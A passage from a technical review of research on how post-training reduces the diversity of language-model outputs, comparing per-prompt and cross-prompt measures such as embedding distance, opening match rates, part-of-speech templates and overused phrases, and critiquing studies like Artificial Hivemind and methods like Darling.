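| Task | Share of the drop that is genuine narrowing |
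|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python problems) | under 10% |

These shares are approximate. For the Think model on GSM8K, the averages in the appendix imply about 70%. The HumanEval figure is especially weak because the comparison among correct answers includes only problems that the model solved at least twice, and the base model did so for few problems.

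The narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With sixteen samples on GSM8K, this method added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the Think model's, partly because the Think model was already at 93% and had little room to improve. But gains also differed on one set of algebra problems where two models had nearly equal accuracy, about 49%. The RL-Zero maths model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, gained 15 points, while the Think model with its reasoning switched off gained 7.

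Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so responses to them cannot be checked for errors. Diversity losses on these prompts were among the largest. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance. One cannot tell from the scores whether particular viewpoints disappeared or the model only phrased the same range of views more uniformly.

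### More varied words, more similar stories

On story prompts, the Think line's per-prompt EAD rose sharply while its embedding distance fell. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 to 2.6, as expected, since it uses the same embeddings. NLI diversity fell only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.12.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied words to express the same content. But part of the rise in EAD may come from post-training reducing repetition within each story, which would not make the sixteen stories any more different from one another. EAD pools the words of all sixteen stories, so repetition within a story lowers it just as similarity between stories does. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and raising the temperature to 1 increased the base model's EAD on stories from 0.23 to 0.36, while its embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

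Karouzos and colleagues calculated all of these scores for each prompt and then averaged them over prompts. The stage-by-stage figures therefore measure only per-prompt diversity, not whether answers to different prompts became more alike.

### The most uniform prompts stay the most uniform

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also followed models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 to each of 100 open-ended prompts already known to draw similar answers. Their main score is the average similarity between a model's responses to one prompt, so it too measures per-prompt diversity. The table converts their averages to embedding distance, but these values are not comparable with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who used a different encoder.

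| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already present after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to it. But for the two Tülu models, which come from the same institute as Olmo, DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance, which is more than modest. The comparison also leaves out the base models, because they need different prompts to give usable answers, so it cannot show how much distance SFT itself removed.

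The rank correlation between prompts' scores at consecutive stages ranged from 0.870 to 0.994 across the four models, so the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly always the most uniform after DPO and reinforcement learning. Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that later stages do not change which prompts produce similar answers.

The correlations support that, but some of the agreement comes from the prompts themselves. A request for a sentence ending in "apple" restricts any model's answers in much the same way at every stage. Correlations between unrelated models would show how much of the stability comes from the prompts. The order can also stay stable despite a large overall drop in diversity, as in the Tülu models.

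Fortier and colleagues go further, arguing that the sameness comes from pretraining and that SFT only reveals or amplifies it. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about a thousand examples and asked it for metaphors about time, doubt and three other topics. When the training data included one metaphor with the image the model was already most likely to use for a topic, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the one added metaphor used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not start using it.

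They describe this as a limit on what SFT can do, but their follow-up shows that the limit depends on quantity, since the model did learn the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies. Real SFT datasets hold millions of examples, and a habit of the teacher models could easily appear in thousands of them. So the experiment is compatible with the two-teacher explanation for Olmo 3.

The evidence from base models is stronger. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before a request for a metaphor about time, 87% of the Llama base model's answers used a river, and 85% of the Olmo 3 base model's answers used a thief. A base model can therefore give very uniform answers if the prompt resembles the start of an assistant's reply. But when three less conventional metaphors came first instead, rivers fell to 27% of the Llama model's answers, and 26 other images shared most of the rest.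 Post-training may then make answers more alike partly by fixing the model in the setting where it is most uniform. It can also change which image is most common. The sample answers from Olmo 3 after SFT compare time to a river, not a thief.

### Both kinds of diversity in story continuations

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared samples for the same prompt with each other, and also compared responses across different prompts. They cut off 3,353 human-written stories partway and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue each opening five times. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a public website, and a collection of stories written to prompts.

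To compare styles, they used an encoder trained to represent how a text is written and ignore what it is about. The table gives the variance of these style embeddings for the *New Yorker* stories. The first column gives the cross-prompt variance, across continuations of different stories, and the second gives the variance across the five continuations of one opening.

| Stage | Across stories (human writers = 1) | Within one opening (base model = 1) |
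|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.49–0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

From the base model to SFT, variance across stories fell by 86% and variance within an opening by only 17%. This is the reverse of what Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF, but Li, Zhu and colleagues caution that this first step combines the effects of training and format. The base model received only the story's opening, while the later models received it inside a chat format with an instruction to continue.

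The change from SFT to the last two stages is easier to interpret because the later models all had the same format. Variance across stories fell by about 40%, and variance among samples for the same opening fell by about half. The second drop would by itself lower variance across stories somewhat. If both columns use the same scale, it could explain the whole 40% drop only if at least about 70% of the variance after SFT was among samples for the same opening. Otherwise, the typical styles of different stories must also have become more alike.

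In the largest OPT model, by contrast, RLHF left cross-prompt embedding distance unchanged. The encoder is one likely reason for the difference, because a style encoder can detect a shared writing style in stories on unrelated subjects, which Sentence-BERT may miss. The models, tasks and training methods also differ, so the comparison does not prove this.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also compared the three sources with one another. Human styles differed by up to 0.61 on a measure of distance between distributions, while the final model's continuations differed by at most 0.01, so the model barely adapted its style to the kind of story it was continuing. However, this comparison leaves out the base model, so it does not show how much of the convergence post-training caused. When they compared base models with finished assistants in three other model families, they found a less uniform loss of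 stylistic variety. All the prompts were openings of English short stories, so the shared style could be specific to fiction and absent when the model writes a recipe or a letter.

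## Openings and templates shared across prompts

A program can find many shared patterns by counting how many responses to different prompts begin with the same words, repeat the same grammatical sequence or contain the same stock phrase. A common writing style is harder to detect in stories on different subjects, and Li, Zhu and colleagues needed an encoder trained to ignore subject matter.

### Why per-prompt scores miss shared patterns

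Most diversity scores, including EAD, cover the whole response, so a shared opening has little effect on them. If sixteen responses of 200 tokens start with the same ten tokens, the proportion of distinct tokens falls by at most about five percentage points, far less than the drops in the OPT models after RLHF.

Stock phrases also have little effect on these scores. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid thousands of overused words and phrases. The models used them 83–92% less often, but a combined score of vocabulary variety stayed at 95–102% of its original value.

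A per-prompt score also cannot distinguish a feature that the prompt determines from one that the model uses everywhere. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) sampled 18 models up to ten times on each of a set of everyday writing tasks, including 30 emails. In 474 of 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the recipient named in the prompt, such as "hi carol thanks for reaching". This repetition is appropriate, since every draft of an email to Carol should greet her. A model that starts emails, essays and recipes with "Great question!" repeats the phrase whatever the prompt, but both habits lower per-prompt diversity in the same way, as with assistants B and D in the earlier example.

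### A small repertoire looks varied in a small sample

Suppose a model starts each response with one of 20 openings, chosen uniformly at random regardless of the prompt. A given opening is absent from n responses with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the expected number of different openings is 20 · (1 − 0.95ⁿ). Sixteen samples of one prompt would contain about 11 on average, and someone reading them may conclude that the model varies its openings well. A pool of 500 responses to 500 prompts would still contain at most 20 different openings.

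The table repeats the calculation for other repertoires. The match rate is the probability that two responses open in the same way.

| Openings in the repertoire | Different openings in 16 samples | Different openings in 500 responses | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 14.9 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 394 | 0.1% |

Sixteen samples from one prompt barely distinguish a repertoire of 100 openings from one of 1,000, and they cannot show whether other prompts draw on the same repertoire. A model with a separate set of 20 openings for each prompt would still show eleven different openings in each prompt's sixteen samples, but 500 when the samples from all prompts are pooled.

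The number of different openings found depends on how many responses the researcher collects, but the expected match rate, which is the probability that two responses share an opening, does not. A small sample still gives a noisy estimate of this rate. Sixteen responses form only 120 pairs, of which about six would match if there were 20 equally likely openings. Dividing one by the match rate gives an effective number of openings, which is the Vendi score of order 2 when similarity is 1 for identical openings and 0 for all others.

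### Measuring the opening match rate

The measurement uses the same grid of prompts and repeated samples as the other scores:

1. Convert each response to lower case and remove headings and greetings.
2. Keep the first few words, for example five.
3. Take one response per prompt and count how many responses, n_f, have each opening f.
4. Compute the share of matching pairs, Σ_f n_f(n_f − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where N is the number of prompts.
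5. Compute the same share among the repeated samples for each prompt, and average it over prompts.

The variance identity for embeddings applies to the two match rates. Each opening can be represented as a list of numbers with a 1 in that opening's position and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two such lists is 1 if the openings match and 0 if they differ, so each match rate is an average similarity. The within-prompt rate minus the cross-prompt rate therefore equals the variance of the prompts' opening distributions. Because a variance cannot be negative, the cross-prompt rate can exceed the within-prompt rate only through sampling error.

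If the within-prompt and cross-prompt rates are both near 90%, the model has one dominant opening for all prompts. If the within-prompt rate is 90% but the cross-prompt rate is 1%, each prompt has its own fixed opening. If both are about 5%, the prompts share a set of openings with an effective size of about 20.

The number of opening words a test compares affects its result. Many unrelated English texts begin with "The", so a match on one word is weak evidence of similarity, while a test that requires a long match misses near-copies. Roongta and colleagues point out that their five-word test treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different. A study can report results for several lengths to show how much they depend on this choice.

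### Openings in recent models

Roongta and colleagues at the startup Slashy covered 112 tasks across email, essays, workplace chat and social posts. For each task, they calculated the share of samples that used the most common five-word opening. They then averaged the shares and rescaled the average so that ten different openings would score 0 and ten identical ones would score 100.

The scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, with a median of 48.7. Converted back to percentages of samples, the most common opening took an average of 32% of a task's samples for DeepSeek, 54% at the median and 92% for Mistral Large. A model that chose evenly among 20 openings would score about 13, lower than any of the 18 models.

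Greetings and headings explain only a little of this. Removing them lowered the scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points, and Mistral Large still scored 90.0. Its vocabulary was about as varied as the other models', and in all four kinds of text, every model used a more varied vocabulary than human writers did. But the vocabulary score is calculated separately for each text, so it cannot detect repetition between texts. Sampling settings may account for some of the differences between models, because Roongta and colleagues used each provider's defaults.

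Roongta and colleagues' opening score compares only samples of the same task, so it measures per-prompt repetition. It cannot show whether Mistral Large has a separate opening for each task or reuses a few across all of them. Other researchers could compute the cross-prompt rate, because the team released all 19,928 outputs and these form the kind of grid it requires.

Two recent papers on creative writing pooled openings across prompts. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) looked at the first three words of models' poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% with "in the hush". At least two model families used each of the most frequent openings, except for two phrases about dust motes that only Gemma 3 used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) looked at the first four words of stories. For the median model, the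 most common opening accounted for 2.7–4.4% of all openings, and the highest figure for any model was 22%.

If the most common opening has a share s, the match rate is at least s² and at most s. For Ministral's poems, it is between 2.8% and 16.8%.

The median shares for stories are far below the 54% that Roongta and colleagues found within a task, even though four-word openings match more easily than five-word ones. The models and writing tasks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that exact opening words depend mostly on the prompt. Across prompts, the model may instead reuse a plan or pattern and fill it with different words.

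### Templates made of parts of speech

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become "determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun."

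Their method has four steps:

1. Software labels every word in a collection of responses with one of 36 part-of-speech tags.
2. It counts all sequences of four to eight tags across the whole collection.
3. The most frequent sequences become the templates. For movie summaries, Shaib and colleagues kept the top 100, the rarest of which occurred four times.
4. They calculate the share of responses that contain at least one template and the number of templates per word.

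They also compressed the tag sequences with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive sequences shrink more.

The main comparison covered GPT-4o and eight open models, including OLMo, Mistral and Llama 2. All are now old. Each model summarised 500 sets of movie reviews, 500 news articles and 500 sets of medical studies. The software always picked the most probable next token, so each input had exactly one output, and any repetition in the results is repetition across prompts.

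The table shows the results for templates of six tags. The human figures are for reference summaries of the same material.

| Task | Human summaries with a template | Model summaries with a template, average | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 46% | 95% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| News | 36% | 90% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical reviews | 83% | 88% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

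Shaib and colleagues found templates in 95% of the models' movie-review summaries, compared with 38% of human texts. The human figure averages the reference summaries with the reviews they were based on. Much of the difference comes from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. In the news data, 98% of the human-written articles contained one, a higher rate than for any model's summaries of them.

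The number of templates per word is a fairer measure. On news, every model used more templates per word than both the human summaries and the articles. On movies, OLMo, Mistral and GPT-4o scored 0.041 to 0.043, barely above the human score of 0.040, while the largest Llama models scored three to four times as high. On medical reviews, which follow strict conventions, only two of the nine models scored higher than people. Models therefore repeated grammatical patterns across prompts more than people did in two of the three tasks, but how much more varied greatly between models.

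More random sampling did not make templates less common. When Shaib and colleagues varied OLMo's temperature between 0.8 and 0.95, about 97% of its movie summaries still contained a template.

### Phrases that models overuse

Another way to find shared patterns is to compare word frequencies with those in human writing. In *Antislop*, a program collects 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit, counts words and short phrases, and divides the frequency of each by its frequency in human text. "Slop" is a popular name for the repetitive prose this picks out.

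In the output of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which leaves out common words such as "against", was 1,192 times as frequent. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

A very large ratio usually means that people almost never use the phrase. It does not measure how many responses contain the phrase, because one story that repeats "Elara" fifty times adds as much to the count as fifty stories that use it once each. The share of responses that contain the phrase is a better measure of how widely it recurs across prompts.

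An earlier study, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), reported this kind of share. It used 1,057 paragraphs from published fiction, journalism and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the instructions. Each prompt therefore had one model response, as a cross-prompt measurement requires, and a human paragraph on the same subject.

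The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the responses. "Sense of", "weight of" and "mix of" were also frequent, but rare or absent in the human paragraphs. All three models used these phrases despite instructions to avoid clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the models' training data overlapped or that one model had learned from another's output, but they did not test either explanation.

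Of the 50 most common part-of-speech templates in the responses, 15 were less frequent in the human paragraphs. One of these covers phrases such as "a mix of pride and" and "a pang of nostalgia and". When 18 professional writers edited the responses, they changed 54% of the passages that fit this template. The other 35 templates were not less frequent in the human paragraphs, so a frequent template is not necessarily a fault.

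All of these phrase counts come from creative or literary writing. *SlopBench* has some evidence from a wider range of tasks. Its 18 models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the four human collections had at most 0.041. Every model's rate was at least twelve times the highest human rate in every kind of text, including emails, essays, chat messages and social posts. However, the human texts were old and often informal, so part of the difference may come from how people typed.

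### How much comes from pretraining

It is tempting to attribute all such patterns to post-training, but Shaib and colleagues found many of them in pretraining data. They listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of the text used to pretrain OLMo. The list included 75% of the templates in OLMo's output and only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. (Their abstract gives 76% and 35% and calls the second group human-authored text.)

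Shaib and colleagues also checked how probable the templates' wording was under earlier checkpoints of OLMo. The first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, already gave text that fit the templates a much higher probability than other text. They conclude that the model learns templates early in pretraining and not during fine-tuning.

This evidence counts against blaming post-training alone, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. Templates are by definition frequent sequences, and a sequence frequent in one collection of English is likely to be frequent in another. Templates taken from human summaries might appear on the list just as often. Shaib and colleagues also did not compare how often OLMo used the templates before and after post-training, which could make a pattern learned in pretraining much more common.

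Models can also repeat particular words across stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for 20,000 stories. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half featured a lighthouse.

"Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data, and 52.7 in the stories from its post-training data. The share of the post-training stories with any of the eleven words rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of post-training data had a disproportionate influence.

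The rise across stages is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each preference pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, so if the rejected responses mention Elias just as often, the pairs don't train the model to favor that name. Hamilton and Mimno also did not generate stories from Olmo's intermediate checkpoints, which would show when lighthouses became common in the model's stories.

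The study's five prompts were all versions of "Write a story", so it is close to repeated sampling of one prompt. It does not show whether Elias appears when a user asks for a story about a football match. The *Antislop* results for "Elara" are better evidence on whether names recur across prompts, because they pool responses to many different writing prompts.

Grammatical templates and favourite names can have different origins. A phrase such as "a mix of pride and" follows a common English construction that any base model will have learned, while the lighthouse keeper is rare in pretraining data. Post-training can amplify either pattern if the judge or the training examples favour it across prompts.

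### Rewards for variety within a prompt

Like the remedies described earlier, a method called *Darling* rewards differences among responses to one prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, compute the reward as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A classifier trained on human judgments decides which responses have equivalent meanings and groups them.
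3. Each response receives a diversity score, the share of the other responses that fall outside its group.
4. The software multiplies this score by the reward model's quality score.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others and score 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, so a "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.6, while one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.7, and training favours the less common joke. If all the responses have the same meaning, every reward is zero and the prompt gives no signal for more variety.

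Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and tested them on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt differ in meaning.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

Darling also had the highest quality scores among the methods compared, so variety within a prompt did not reduce quality here. The results again show that word counts can miss a loss of variety. GRPO removed 61% of the smaller model's distinct answers, but the model's share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

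*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rewards unusual choices one token at a time. A small additional network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. The bonus grows with the prediction error, but is zero when the chosen token was the most probable one. The network keeps learning during training, so a choice that becomes common also becomes predictable and earns a smaller bonus.

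This signal can extend beyond one prompt because the same network learns from responses to all of them. If many responses use the same unusual opening, the network may learn to predict it, which would shrink the bonus for that opening. But the internal state also depends on the prompt, so the bonus would shrink across prompts only if the network generalises from one prompt to another.

The paper did not test for openings and templates shared across prompts. It scored ten completions per prompt and averaged the results, which measures per-prompt diversity. On Reddit summaries, Gemma 2B's share of distinct n-grams was 0.404 after SFT, 0.213 after standard RLHF and 0.284 after RLHF with a curiosity bonus, so the bonus recovered about 37% of the loss. For Gemma 7B, it recovered about 8%.

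### Shared patterns that these rewards can leave in place

A reward for variety within a prompt can also reduce sharing across prompts if it applies to the shared feature itself, such as the opening. Responses to different prompts cannot match at a higher rate than responses to the same prompt. If training lowers the within-prompt match rate for openings to 5%, the cross-prompt rate can be at most 5%. The model may still use the same 20 openings for every prompt, but no single opening can dominate.

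Darling's classifier compares meaning, so it counts two different jokes as different even if both begin with "Great question!". The diversity score therefore does not penalise the shared opening. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that begin this way, Darling's reward will still favour them.

Training can make a model's recommendations more varied while its answers still share a layout, as in an example that Li, Zhang and colleagues chose to illustrate their method. A user who wants a leather wallet asks for one shop to try. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons each time. But all four of the later answers give the name of the shop, then a full stop, then a sentence that starts with "They" or "They're". In two of them, that sentence begins "They specialize in leather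 goods, offer a". Four answers to one prompt cannot show how widely the model uses that layout.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined this kind of gap in creative writing. Its abstract criticises earlier work for measuring success with word-based and embedding-based scores. The paper instead looked at the type of opening and the emotional arc, or how the emotions in a piece develop. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve it. A preliminary diagnosis is that the collapse comes from implicit preference signals that the model exploits and training then amplifies.

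This is the most direct evidence that such techniques can leave shared patterns in place, and it fits the account of how a judge's style preference spreads an opening. But the abstract does not name the techniques, so the finding may not apply to Darling or to curiosity-driven RLHF. It also gives no effect sizes and does not specify whether the collapse occurred within prompts, across them or both. If opening types collapsed within each prompt, they could still differ between prompts.

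Other recent methods have a similar limitation. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* gives more weight to training examples that differ from others with the same prompt. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, add responses from the base model to the training data for each prompt, which brings back answers that post-training had made rare. But the post-trained model first rewrites those responses and may add its usual phrasing.

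### Removing a pattern from the whole pool

A method can also target shared patterns directly. In *Antislop*, a program compiles a list of a model's most overused expressions from its responses to many prompts. When one of them appears as the model writes, the program goes back to the expression's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This removed every listed expression in the tests, but frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69–96%.

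Paech and colleagues therefore used the corrections as training data. If a model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara", training makes "Elara" less probable and raises the probability of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". This training made the listed patterns 83–92% rarer and kept writing quality within 1% of the original model's. DPO on the same corrections removed 80–82% of the patterns but lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

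The method works only on expressions on the list. If the model started calling every princess Nadia, someone would have to compile a new list.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tracks the names used in earlier stories instead of relying on a fixed list. The software prompts the model for several candidate names and penalises those already used often. The share of a favourite such as "Elara" soon collapsed with the penalty but held for the whole run without it. The paper proposes the same procedure for opening lines and stock phrases, but warns that these are harder to replace. Changing a phrase, unlike changing a name, means rewriting the rest of the sentence, which could make the prose worse.

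## Baselines and study design

Most results so far come from comparing a model with itself before some stage of training. This comparison shows whether variety fell, but not whether the remaining variety is low. Judging that requires a comparison with other texts, and the choice of texts can change the conclusion.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made an influential claim that model outputs are too alike. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, using temperature 1 and excluding the least likely tokens. The average embedding similarity between a model's responses to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases for the 25 models they discuss in detail, and in 70% of cases for the full list of models. Different models also gave similar answers to the same prompt,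 with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

An average similarity of 0.8, or an embedding distance of 0.2, does not on its own show whether the answers are unusually alike.

### When two prompts count as different

Jiang and colleagues also tested prompts that differ only in wording. They gave 42 models 30 queries and their paraphrases, and sampled 20 responses to each. The average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases.

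By the variance identity for embeddings, the prompt's wording accounts for a distance of 0.04, or 18% of the distance between responses to different paraphrases. Responses to unrelated prompts from the same collection have a similarity of only about 0.11, so the choice of prompt would account for a distance of about 0.71, or 80% of the cross-prompt distance. The exact figures depend on the models and prompts, but the measured prompt dependence varies greatly with what counts as a different prompt.

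Paraphrases are most useful for checking per-prompt diversity, because they show whether a model's most common answer depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In one of the examples, every response compared time to a river, however the request was phrased. Paraphrases are a poor test for a template that a model uses everywhere, because rewording a request for a metaphor doesn't change the task.

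Prompts can share a task but differ in subject, like the Reddit posts that Kirk and colleagues used for summarization. A pattern shared by the outputs may then occur only in summaries. A study should therefore report similarity separately for paraphrased prompts, different subjects within a task, and different tasks.

Prompts also differ in how many good answers they allow. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to the same 100 prompts and measured how much the lists overlapped. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 prompts. The overlap averaged 6.5 times the chance level for the 24 narrowest prompts, such as requests to paraphrase a text, and 1.1 times for the 13 widest. They also counted how many of the listed ideas closely matched a term in the prompt, because models may agree on those ideas simply by repeating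 the question.

The contrast between narrow and wide prompts is partly circular. Wigler and Tsfasman calculated a prompt's width from the number of different ideas and from the overlap between models, so prompts with high overlap tend to count as narrow by definition. Judging width from human answers would avoid this problem.

### Sharing a prompt already raises similarity

Jiang and colleagues compared their 0.8 with a baseline of random pairs of responses, which nearly always answer different prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to exceed. A random pair might consist of an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people answering the same question in the same language would write texts more alike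 than these.

They proposed comparing responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. They used responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings. For 15 prompts, a language model read 100 responses per prompt and labelled the main idea of each. The labels are a useful check because the algorithm's groups come from the same embeddings used to measure similarity.

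| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by embedding group | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all ideas, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two different ideas in answer to one prompt thus typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Sharing a prompt therefore explains much of the similarity that looked high compared with the 0.11 reference. It doesn't explain all of it, because the original same-prompt figure for scores above 0.8 is still 1.9 or 3.1 times the different-idea figure, depending on how one identifies the ideas.

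Those ratios are rough. The figures in the last row come from min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, rather than the standard settings. Jiang and colleagues describe them as shares of response pairs, but the chart's caption refers to the average similarity for each prompt. If they are averages, they are not directly comparable with shares of individual pairs. The last row also describes repetition within single models, while the different-idea pairs appear to come from a pool of many models. Two responses from one model are usually more alike than two from different models, which may explain some of the excess.

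Another limitation is that models wrote all the responses. If every model answers a request for a metaphor in the same tone and at the same length, the different-idea score already includes this shared style. The score therefore corrects for the style as well as the prompt, and could hide some of the sameness it is meant to detect.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested for style across prompts. Two responses to different prompts had an embedding similarity of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different models. The researchers conclude that style alone adds almost nothing to similarity without a shared topic. This is right for embedding similarity, but it is weak evidence that models lack a house style, because other methods find recurring openings and grammatical templates. The result is better evidence that averaging over embeddings of unrelated responses can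 miss such a style.

### Two clusters or one

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart of metaphors about time. *Artificial Hivemind* originally described these responses as falling into just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 responses from the original data, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. They reject the two-cluster description but not the finding that responses are concentrated, since their own labels show very high concentration.

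Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so results for time overstate how uniform metaphors are in general. Across all twelve topics, however, the newer models' responses were still only about as varied as those in the original study, with an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's responses to the same prompt.

The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautiously worded than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It calls the random pairs a reference for scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", and describes the two clusters as prominent regions in a two-dimensional chart. It also presents changes to training as one part of a broader solution, whereas the quoted version said solutions were needed at the training level. These changes address the main criticisms, whether or not Jiang and colleagues made them in response.

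### Scoring meaning and form separately

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what embedding similarity detects. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses from the Jiang collection, with three ratings for each pair. They first judged overall similarity, and later meaning and form separately. Both contributed to the overall rating, meaning more than form.

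Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A score that used the same encoder but matched the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Whether both responses used lists correlated much more strongly with form, at 0.590. The researchers had edited some pairs to change their form while keeping their content, which somewhat favours this result. Still, the test confirms that embedding distance alone is a poor way to detect a shared layout.

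Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 valid responses per model and prompt. They removed style instructions from the prompts, since a request for bullet points would make every model use them. For each of 25 features, they measured the distance between responses from the same model to the same prompt, between responses from different models to the same prompt, and between random pairs drawn from all prompts and models. The table shows six of the features.

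| Feature | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 |
| Closing template | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 |

They summarise each row with a normalised score:

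N = (D_random − D_different models) / (D_random − D_same model)

N is 1 when different models' outputs are as close to one another as a single model's samples are, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. It is 0.905 for embeddings and 0.115 for opening templates, so the models write about similar things but begin in different ways. Using embeddings alone would greatly overstate how alike the models are in form.

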